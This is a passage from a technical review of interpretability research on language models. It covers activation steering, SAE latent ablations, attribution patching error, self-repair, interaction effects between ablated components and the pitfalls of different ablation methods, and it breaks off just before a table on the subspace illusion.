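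Steering towards affective empathy raised a classifier's score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. These gains are 26%, 8% and 4% of the difference between the models' ordinary replies to emotional and to neutral prompts. Steering changed much of Qwen's text, so its limited gain wasn't simply because the steering was too weak. A ceiling effect may explain some of the shortfall, because 40 of the 50 test prompts were already emotional and drew warm replies without steering. But replies to the ten neutral prompts had plenty of room to score higher, and they contributed almost nothing to the gain.

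Steering for cognitive empathy did not change the score, but Jisun shows that this result is inconclusive. The classifier couldn't reliably tell apart 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding, so it would have missed an effect of that size. Ablating Gemma's cognitive direction at every layer did lower the score, from 0.31 to 0.11, which suggests that the direction matters even though adding more of it had no measurable effect.

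Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, had far more success controlling the output language. For each layer of seven models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, Srivastav collected activations on thousands of translated sentence pairs, computed the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and kept the component that best separated the two languages. In Qwen3.5-2B, adding this direction at layer 18 changed English output to 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% after a push of the same size in a random direction. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% after a random push.

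The principal component also beat the mean difference in this model. With pushes of matched size, it switched the output from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the mean difference, and from Chinese to English in 47.5%, compared with 25.2%. Haufe's formula suggests one possible reason. Principal components are eigenvectors of $\Sigma_h$, and for an eigenvector the filter, used for reading, is parallel to the pattern, used for writing. Srivastav didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't guarantee that later layers respond to the axis.

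Steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it. Strong steering in late layers made the text repetitive. Removing the language axis from early and middle layers of Qwen3.5-2B left Chinese output almost unchanged, so the model doesn't depend on that one direction at those layers.

Nobody has isolated what separates the successes from the failures. One possible explanation is that some concepts are more directly tied to particular tokens than others. Language and formatting are choices about which tokens to write, so a direction that promotes the right tokens changes them directly. Whether a place exists is a fact about the question, and the model needs a further step to turn that fact into a refusal. Empathy is spread over a whole reply, and no particular token expresses it. Sentiment fits this explanation only if it is measured by the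 next word, as Sadeghi and Becker measured it.

The difference between the two results may also come from how each study searched for a place to steer. Srivastav tried nearly every layer in most of the models at many strengths, and across those settings only 7% to 29% of the English-to-Chinese outputs switched language without heavy repetition. Jisun chose layers mainly by how well they detected empathy. In Llama, the affective gain appeared at layer 10 but not at layer 5, which was the best layer for detection after accounting for surface features of the text. A full sweep might have found stronger control over empathy, and choosing a layer for the language axis by detection alone might have led to one where steering fails.

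The studies also differ in measurement. A program can count Chinese characters exactly, while Jisun's panel of six human raters was close to chance at picking the warmer of two replies written to differ in warmth. Because the concept, the search and the measure all differ between the studies, the results can't show which of them matters most.

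## Why the same intervention has different effects in different contexts

A direct measurement of an intervention's effect can still lead to bad forecasts, because researchers usually report an average over many inputs. Suppose that adding some direction raises a token's logit by 3 in 60% of contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other 40%. The mean effect is

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-2) = +1$$

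Anyone who forecasts a rise from this mean gets the sign wrong in 40% of contexts, and a forecast of exactly +1 is never right. Averaging over more contexts estimates the mean more precisely but doesn't reduce these errors. The individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so after 10,000 contexts the standard error of the mean is only about 0.02, yet the forecast still has the wrong sign just as often. A better forecast requires a way to tell the two kinds of context apart.

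### A fixed push and a changing response

Removing SAE latent $i$ subtracts $z_i f_i$ from the rebuilt activation. The decoder direction $f_i$ is the same on every input, and only the scale $z_i$ varies. But the later layers then transform this change, and what they do to it depends on the input. Let $F_c(h)$ be the logits that the rest of the network computes from the activation $h$ in context $c$. For a small push of size $\alpha$ along $v$,

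$$F_c(h + \alpha v) - F_c(h) \approx \alpha\, J_c(h)\, v$$

Here $J_c(h)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes as each coordinate of $h$ changes. Removing latent $i$ means setting $\alpha v = -z_i f_i$. In a real network, the Jacobian varies with both $h$ and $c$. If the later layers always applied the same linear map, the Jacobian would be constant, and removing a given latent would always change the logits along the same line.

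A product of two activations is enough to reproduce the example above. Let the logit be $y = h_1 h_2$, and add 1 to $h_1$. The logit changes by $h_2$, so if $h_2$ is 3 in 60% of contexts and −2 in the rest, the effects are +3 and −2. The first-order approximation is exact here, so the forecast is wrong only if it uses the average Jacobian instead of the Jacobian in each context. Transformers contain many products like $h_1 h_2$, because attention multiplies information from other tokens by weights that also depend on the text.

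*First-Order Steering* (2026) deliberately replaces an input-dependent term with a fixed approximation. Its method turns the weight changes learned in fine-tuning into steering vectors, and the first-order term it derives depends on the input. The method therefore fits one matrix to the Jacobians of many sample activations. The matrix with the smallest squared error is their average, so the resulting fixed vector takes little compute to apply but does not reflect differences between inputs.

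The approximation itself also breaks down when the change is large or the later layers bend sharply. This matters in practice because many researchers use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an interchange intervention as the gradient times the change in activation, $\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$, where $M$ is the output of interest. One backward pass gives an estimate for every component at once. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

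$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They compared the estimates with real interventions in models of up to 9 billion parameters, looking at the five components with the largest true effects. The average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. It was worst on factual recall, at 42% or more in all five models tested. Adding the second-order term usually helped, but on one task in Pythia-410M it doubled the error, from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for an expansion around the starting point. Splitting the change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. On factual recall, even five steps left errors of 32% to 64%.

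Examining the component alone cannot reveal these errors. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component they patched, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. *AtP* (2024) had earlier identified two ways in which gradients miss important components. The first is saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change hardly moves its attention and the gradient is close to zero, but a large enough change can move the attention elsewhere. The second is cancellation between positive and negative effects.

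Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in an early layer towards various directions and measured how far the activations near the output moved. Small rotations had little effect, but past some angle the effect rose steeply. That angle was smaller for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", than for mixtures of two such directions. A gradient measured where the response is flat would predict almost no effect from a larger rotation that in fact has a large one. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) similarly describes regions within which the output barely changes, with boundaries that sharpen during training. The same push could therefore have little effect on an activation in the middle of a region and a large effect on one near its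 edge.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how often an SAE latent has the same effect in every context. They studied three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. Borrowing a distinction from programming, they call a feature value-like if it corresponds to a fixed piece of information, such as Paris, and pointer-like if it corresponds to an operation, such as copying, that acts on whatever the prompt supplies.

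To find pointer-like features they wrote 50,000 prompts for each of four tasks, keeping only prompts that the model got right:

- In sequence copying, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- In word content, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, and the model has to find the triggers in a new list and give their label.
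- In rule completion, the prompt gives invented rules such as "Every storpist is a stopin" and asks the model to apply one.
- In translation, the prompt sets the languages, but the answer comes from vocabulary the model already knows. Hoang and colleagues treat this task as a hybrid.

A latent counted as pointer-like if it was active at the last token on at least 90% of a task's prompts, and consistently across different templates and examples. Each combination of task and SAE had between 4 and 78 such latents. The total of 239 includes 57 from the translation task and counts a latent once for each task in which it qualified.

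The value-like features came from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities. A learned mask picked out latents that help change a city's country without changing its other attributes. The label "value-like" seems imprecise for some of them, because the mask kept 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, a fifth of the dictionary, and so many are unlikely to be specifically about countries.

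Hoang and colleagues also used ablation to check whether the pointer-like latents affect the output. They set all the selected latents for a task to zero at the last token, then did the same with 20 control sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly they were active. In the word-content task, ablating nine latents of the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the control sets cut it to 93.6% on average. Ablating the selected latents reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the gap was sometimes small. For copying with the ReLU SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the selected latents and 98.3% after ablating the controls.

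### Looking for a shared direction

The researchers then removed one latent at a time. For each latent they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, and ran the rest of the model twice on each, once from the SAE's full reconstruction $\bar h$ and once from the reconstruction without that latent:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = F_c(\bar h - z_j f_j) - F_c(\bar h)$$

Using $\bar h$ rather than the original activation as the baseline keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the comparison. The result is one vector of logit changes per context, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Hoang and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1, giving $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and looked for the simplest shape that fitted the set. They tried the shapes in this order:

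1. **One shared direction.** The average cosine between pairs of effects has to be at least 0.80.
2. **An axis.** At least 80% of the variation lies along one line, with at least 15% of contexts on each side of zero.
3. **Several directions.** The effects form two to four clusters, each with an internal average cosine of at least 0.70, that persist when the researchers refit them on subsets of the contexts.
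4. **A low-dimensional span.** Two, three, four or eight dimensions hold at least 90% of the variation.
5. **A mean plus structured deviations.** The effects share an average direction, and a few dimensions hold most of the variation around it.

The opening example would fail the first test and pass the second. With a single logit, the cosine between two effects is 1 if their signs agree and −1 if they don't. If the signs split 60 to 40 over many contexts, the average cosine is about $(0.6 - 0.4)^2 = 0.04$, and the smaller side holds 40% of the contexts.

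A set of effects that failed all five tests could still get a weaker label, such as "unresolved" for effects that spread over many dimensions. If no weaker label fitted, the set's geometry was "undefined". The table leaves out value-like latents with too little usable evidence, usually because they had fewer than eight usable contexts.

| Features | Total | One direction | Axis or several directions | Low-dimensional | Unresolved or diffuse | Undefined |
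|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 12 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 11 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 3 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

Latents with one consistent direction are rare in every row. They aren't noticeably more common among value-like features (0.1% to 1.2%) than among pointer-like ones (1.3%), although three cases are too few to compare properly. The low-dimensional column holds 14% to 36% of value-like features but only about 1% of pointer-like ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France might favour a rival country in one prompt and a different language in another, so its effects would cover a few directions rather than one.

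The significance of these counts depends partly on the thresholds. An "undefined" latent is one that passed none of the tests, but its effects aren't necessarily random. Hoang and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to such cases, which make up two thirds of the pointer-like features. The cutoff of 0.80 is also demanding. Suppose every effect of a latent has a cosine of 0.8 with one common direction, and the remainders are unrelated. Any two effects then have a cosine of only $0.8^2 = 0.64$, so the latent fails, although someone steering with it might find it quite dependable.

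Two other choices could make effects look more scattered than they are. Scaling every vector to length 1 gives equal weight to contexts where the latent barely matters and contexts where it matters a lot. The researchers also validated the method with the model in a 16-bit number format, and if they used that format throughout, rounding errors could account for some of the scatter in weak effects. The tests also cover the whole vocabulary, whereas people who steer a model often care about a few tokens. Results are better on that narrower question. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that ablating a feature tied to one token lowers that token's logit across six models and three families of SAE, although a token could depend on its feature in one SAE and hardly at all in another.

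These results come from one layer of one small model. Layer 12 is near the middle of Gemma-2 2B, so many later layers can transform the change. Arad and colleagues found that latents with a strong, direct effect on the output are mostly in the last third of that model, so effects there may well be more consistent. The experiment also removed latents at their natural strength, and amplifying them could give a different pattern.

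### Steering vectors that backfire on some inputs

The effects of steering vectors made from labelled examples vary in the same way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions and behaviour, using Llama-2 7B Chat and Qwen-1.5 14B Chat. For each set, they computed a vector as the mean difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. They added this vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length, and recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A question's steerability is the slope of this difference against the strength. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

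In several sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Some sets split into two clusters, much like the +3 and −2 example. Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the format of the question. In one set, steering worked better when the matching answer was labelled B, and in another it worked better when that answer was labelled A, even though they had balanced the labels in the training data. In those sets, a forecast that used the label would be more accurate than one based on the average alone. In many other sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

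*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) repeated the measurement on 36 of these sets with seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven had a positive average effect, but each moved about a third of the test questions in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. It includes any fall in the logit difference, however small, so it doesn't mean that a third of the answers got worse. Vectors from different prompts often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they worked about equally well on the same set. A better prompt is therefore unlikely to fix an unreliable vector.

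When the activation differences from individual training examples pointed the same way, the steering vector had a larger effect and backfired less often. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering fails when a behaviour has no good linear representation, so that a single shift can't approximate it. This is probably part of the explanation, but a good linear representation isn't enough. In the product example, $h_1$ could represent the concept perfectly and the effect of raising it would still reverse whenever $h_2$ is negative. The effect also depends on what later layers do with the direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found, across 24 families of concepts, that steering worked better when the concept's direction lined up with the model's map from activations to tokens.

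One response is to vary the intervention with the input. In the product example, adding 1 to $h_1$ when $h_2$ is 3 and subtracting 1 when it is −2 raises the logit every time, by an average of 2.6, compared with 1 if we always add 1. *IDEEA* (2026) keeps several directions for a concept and picks one based on where the current activation lies. *MetaSteer* (2026) trains an adapter whose effect on the activations can vary with the instruction and the concept. These methods may give better control, but predicting their effects still requires knowing why different inputs need different interventions.

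Averaging over prompts also makes explanations of larger parts of a network look more accurate than they are. The best-known example is a circuit, or set of components, that is supposed to explain how GPT-2 finishes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Researchers score it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains. A circuit that recovers 50% of the preference on half of the prompts and 150% on the rest would average a perfect 100%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Using one circuit for all prompts doesn't seem to be the main reason the scores vary, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026)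 reports that they still vary a lot when each prompt gets its own circuit.

### Steering where the feature is normally inactive

An SAE latent is zero on most text, but steering usually adds its direction everywhere. Much of the effect can therefore come from contexts that a description based on the latent's activations doesn't cover.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is the clearest case study. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features labeled as relating to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions was mostly preserved for all 29 between −5 and 5, and fell sharply beyond that range. The researchers then looked at what else changed between −5 and 5.

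Steering with a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias raised a benchmark's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't particularly active on text about age. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering with the feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%. A feature for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives had more consistent effects, tending to lower bias scores in all nine of the benchmark's categories.

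The numbers are rough because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. The abortion result may also have less to do with steering than it appears. Views on abortion and immigration tend to go together in American politics, and a model trained on people's writing would learn that association. In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that prompting the model had side effects similar in size to those of steering. If the model links the two topics, a forecast of either method's effects has to account for that link.

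### Describing an operation and the value it acts on

An intervention's effects can be predictable even when they share no direction across contexts. For example, removing an ideal copying latent would lower the logit of the word being copied by 3 and do nothing else. If the model copies a different word in each of 64 contexts, any two of the logit changes have a cosine of 0, and no small set of directions can describe them. The tests that Hoang and colleagues used would find no shared direction, but someone who knew the rule for this latent could predict the effect exactly in every context.

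Unlike a label such as "copying", that sentence gives the operation, the word in the prompt that supplies the value, and the size of the effect. The ablation results suggest that some of Gemma's latents could be described this way. Removing the nine word-content latents made the model lose the right answer on about four prompts in five, although the right answer was a different word in different prompts. The effect is fairly regular when described as a loss of whichever label is correct for the prompt, but irregular when described as a list of tokens. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ablation removed all nine latents together and any one of them may have a less regular effect.

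Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested such a description directly in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves through an eight-state system and write down the state after each move. One part of the state, a hidden bit, depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the model's activations at one written state and left the text unchanged. They described the edited part of the activations as storing the bit, and the model as computing the next state by applying the next move to it.

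This gives a definite prediction for every prompt. When the edited and original states lead to different next bits, the model gave the bit that follows from the edited state 80% of the time in one system and 91% in another. Edits of the same rank elsewhere in the activation did so about 2% of the time. When the edit stayed the same but the upcoming move changed, the model's answer usually changed to match. The mean effect would not show this, because the edit turns the next bit from 0 to 1 in some contexts and from 1 to 0 in others. If the two are equally common, the edit's average effect on the logit of "1" is about zero.

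The right output doesn't prove that an intervention works by changing the hidden bit. Shih and colleagues also steered the same model with a function vector, a direction averaged from the outputs of attention heads on worked examples. It produced the intended next state on 64% of new prompts in the first system, not far below the 80% from editing the bit. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the bit. Later layers might convert the rest into a change of the bit. Or the vector might push towards the answer without changing the bit, in which case the explanation "it flips the hidden bit" would predict later moves incorrectly.

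Shih and colleagues knew the rule in advance because they had trained the model to follow it. A researcher working with a latent from an ordinary SAE has to work out which part of the prompt supplies the value, then check the prediction on prompts that supply new values.

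## When an intervention understates or overstates what a feature does

Even on a single prompt, where no averaging is involved, an intervention can mislead us about what a feature does in the unaltered network. Removing a feature may not change the output because another part of the network does the same thing. An intervention can also produce exactly the predicted output by putting the network into a state that no real input produces, in which case the match is weak evidence about how the network normally works.

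### Redundancy and preemption

Suppose that the output is $y = \max(A, B)$ and that both units are 1:

| Change | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two units are redundant, a researcher who ablates one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output completely. In a related case, preemption, the second unit stays inactive while the first one works. For example, let $A = c$, $B = c - A$ and $y = A + B$. On unaltered runs, B is always 0. Setting A to 0 when $c = 1$ raises B to 1, so the output doesn't change. A researcher who only observed activations would dismiss B because it is never active, and one who ablated single units would dismiss both.

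To measure what A contributes by itself, the researcher has to remove A while holding B at its usual value of 0. The output then falls from 1 to 0, so A's direct effect is 1, which is the correct prediction when B is held fixed. If B is free to react to the removal, the correct prediction is A's total effect, which is 0.

### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a fact. They computed a layer's direct effect by applying the unembedding matrix to its output alone, which gives the amount the layer adds to the logit of the model's top token. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt, recomputed the later layers, and measured the change in the same logit.

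The researchers expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers also lose an input. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Some later MLP layers that had been lowering the logit also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training), so it is not obvious why it would have learned to compensate for missing parts.

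Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer, on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on the correct next token. If a head normally adds 0.5 to that token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

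Many later-layer heads in several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the result of removing them. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the logit of the correct answer.

Part of this has nothing to do with a backup. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the factor falls to some $S'$ and everything else in the stream counts for more. If no other component reacts, the change in the logit is

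$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5, and the factor falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, then the first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the lost direct effect, even though no other component has replaced the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

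Another part of self-repair comes from erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined, so a researcher could not pick a few backup neurons to switch off in advance.

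More recent work suggests that erasure is routine in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream on unaltered text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, these vectors had an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two vectors were equally long, the second layer would cancel about a fifth of what the first had just written. The pattern develops during pretraining, and when the researchers altered one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

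Ablating the first layer would then remove both the layer's contribution and the correction to it, and so understate what the layer wrote. But this can't be the whole explanation of self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but shows no such pattern between adjacent layers.

### Interaction terms

The effect of changing a component can depend on the state of everything else, and Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of when this matters. Researchers who compare a clean prompt $a$ with a corrupted prompt $a'$ can patch a component $M$ in two ways. In noising, they run the clean prompt, give $M$ its value from the corrupted one, and measure how much the output falls. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt, give $M$ its clean value, and measure how much the output recovers. The two differ by an interaction term:

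$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Here $Y(a', M(a))$ is the output on the corrupted prompt with $M$ at its clean value, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus this term. With two units that are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching A gives:

| Output | Noising effect of A | Denoising effect of A | Interaction |
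|---|---|---|---|
| $A + B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(A, B)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $A \times B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising misses A when B can replace it, and denoising misses A when it needs B. In a transformer there is always something for a component to interact with, because the residual stream carries information around it. When the downstream computation is smooth, the size of the interaction is

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B$$

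where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component and in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the computation that follows. Prompts that differ in one word keep both changes small. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of attention heads had a rank correlation of 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. On a task that compares years, where the prompts differ more, the correlation was 0.513. In the larger GPT-2 XL it was 0.10 on the same task.

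The circuit that GPT-2 small uses to finish sentences about John and Mary is useful for checking what these terms mean, because Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped it in 2022 partly by ablating groups of heads together. They found "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup heads, which do more of this when the name movers are missing. One name mover has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.575, but its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks 12th. Four of the backup heads rank between 4th and 12th by denoising effect but between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

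Ranking by denoising creates the opposite problem. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them is in the top 26 by denoising. Their output is useful only to other heads, which cannot use it on a corrupted prompt.

Choosing more similar prompts would shrink the interactions but wouldn't solve this problem. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the rankings nearly agree, but the noising ranking omits all four of the circuit's induction heads (heads that continue a repeated pattern), including one that ranked second with the original prompts. Those heads respond to a repeated name, and the prompt still contains one after the swap.

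Interactions between groups can make a circuit seem more important than the whole set of heads that contains it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how much three ablations reduced the preference for the correct name:

| Ablated heads | Fall in preference (logits) |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the effects were additive, the last figure would be 6.19. The 118 other heads help when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is gone, removing them raises the preference for the correct name by about 1.1. The statement "these heads support the right answer" therefore predicts the effect of one ablation correctly but gets the sign of the other wrong.

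Calculating one head's interaction with the rest of the model takes only four runs per pair of prompts, but it doesn't show which other heads are involved. Finding those heads takes much more computation, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible subsets. Three of the four backup heads with negative interactions had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they were interacting with other parts of the model. Another backup head had almost no interaction when measured by itself, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

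Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend treating interactions as a warning that an effect depends on the rest of the model, rather than trying to eliminate them. This is sensible, but they could interpret the signs in this circuit largely because earlier researchers had worked out what its heads do.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablations

Ablation can also exaggerate what a feature does. Suppose an activation is 11 when a concept is present and 9 when it is absent, and the output equals the activation. When the concept is present, setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 11, but replacing it with the value from an input without the concept lowers the output by only 2. The other 9 comes from removing a constant that has nothing to do with the concept.

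If the concept is present half of the time, mean ablation sets the activation to 10. This keeps most of the constant, but the activation is never 10 on real inputs. Resampled ablation uses 9 or 11, which do occur on real inputs, but adds some randomness.

The choice of ablation method affects results in real models. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation always shrank the normalisation factor, while mean ablation did so 99% of the time and resampled ablation 91%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though that head had been helping to predict it.

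Resampling doesn't guarantee a natural state either, because realistic values can form an unrealistic combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. They also measured activations in language models and found that three common techniques (mean-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and a learned interchange intervention) all moved them away from their natural distribution.

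Such a departure is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. The risk is that it activates something that real inputs leave idle. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a small network adds up three units,

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

and answers "class A" if the total is positive. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The mean difference between the two classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the class B activations gives the last two rows:

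| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns both class B inputs into class A, a perfect score. But the first changes class only through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the outputs would count this change as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

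Strong steering raises the same concern. Grant and colleagues point to experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15, which could easily take a model far from any state it reaches on real text.

### Reconstruction error in SAE experiments

An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so inserting its reconstruction changes the output even if every latent stays in place. Let $\bar h$ be the reconstruction of the activation $h$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network. If a researcher ablates latent $i$ in the reconstruction and compares the result with the original run, the measured change has two parts:

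$$F(\bar h - z_i f_i) - F(h) = \underbrace{F(\bar h - z_i f_i) - F(\bar h)}_{\text{removing the latent}} + \underbrace{F(\bar h) - F(h)}_{\text{reconstruction error}}$$

Suppose the reconstruction alone lowers the answer's logit by 0.8, and removing the latent lowers it by a further 0.1. Comparing the run without the latent to the original model would make the latent's effect look nine times as large as it is. The reconstruction error would also add the same 0.8 to the measured effect of every latent tested on that prompt, which could make unrelated latents seem to share an effect. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by starting both runs from the reconstruction.

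Another option is to subtract $z_i f_i$ from the original activation, which keeps the part that the SAE failed to capture. This measures the latent's effect in the original model, whereas the first method measures it in a slightly degraded version. The two methods can give different results if later layers respond to the part the SAE missed.

### The subspace illusion

An interchange intervention on a single direction can change the output through a coordinate that the network never uses. Suppose that $h_1$ is 1 or −1 depending on a concept but affects nothing, and that $h_2$ determines the output but is always 0. Now take the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$. The activation (1, 0) has a projection of $1/\sqrt 2$ onto it, and (−1, 0) has a projection of $-1/\sqrt 2$. Patching from the first into the second along $v$ gives

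$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output changes from 0 to 1 because the intervention combines the difference between the inputs, which is in $h_1$, with the effect of $h_2$ on the output. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output. Patching the whole activation doesn't either, because the result is (1, 0).

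Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent so that interchange interventions along it give the intended outputs. They searched for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name in the John and Mary sentences comes first or second, once in the hidden neurons of one MLP layer and once in the residual stream just after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task.

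The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the preference disappears on average, and above 100% it reverses.

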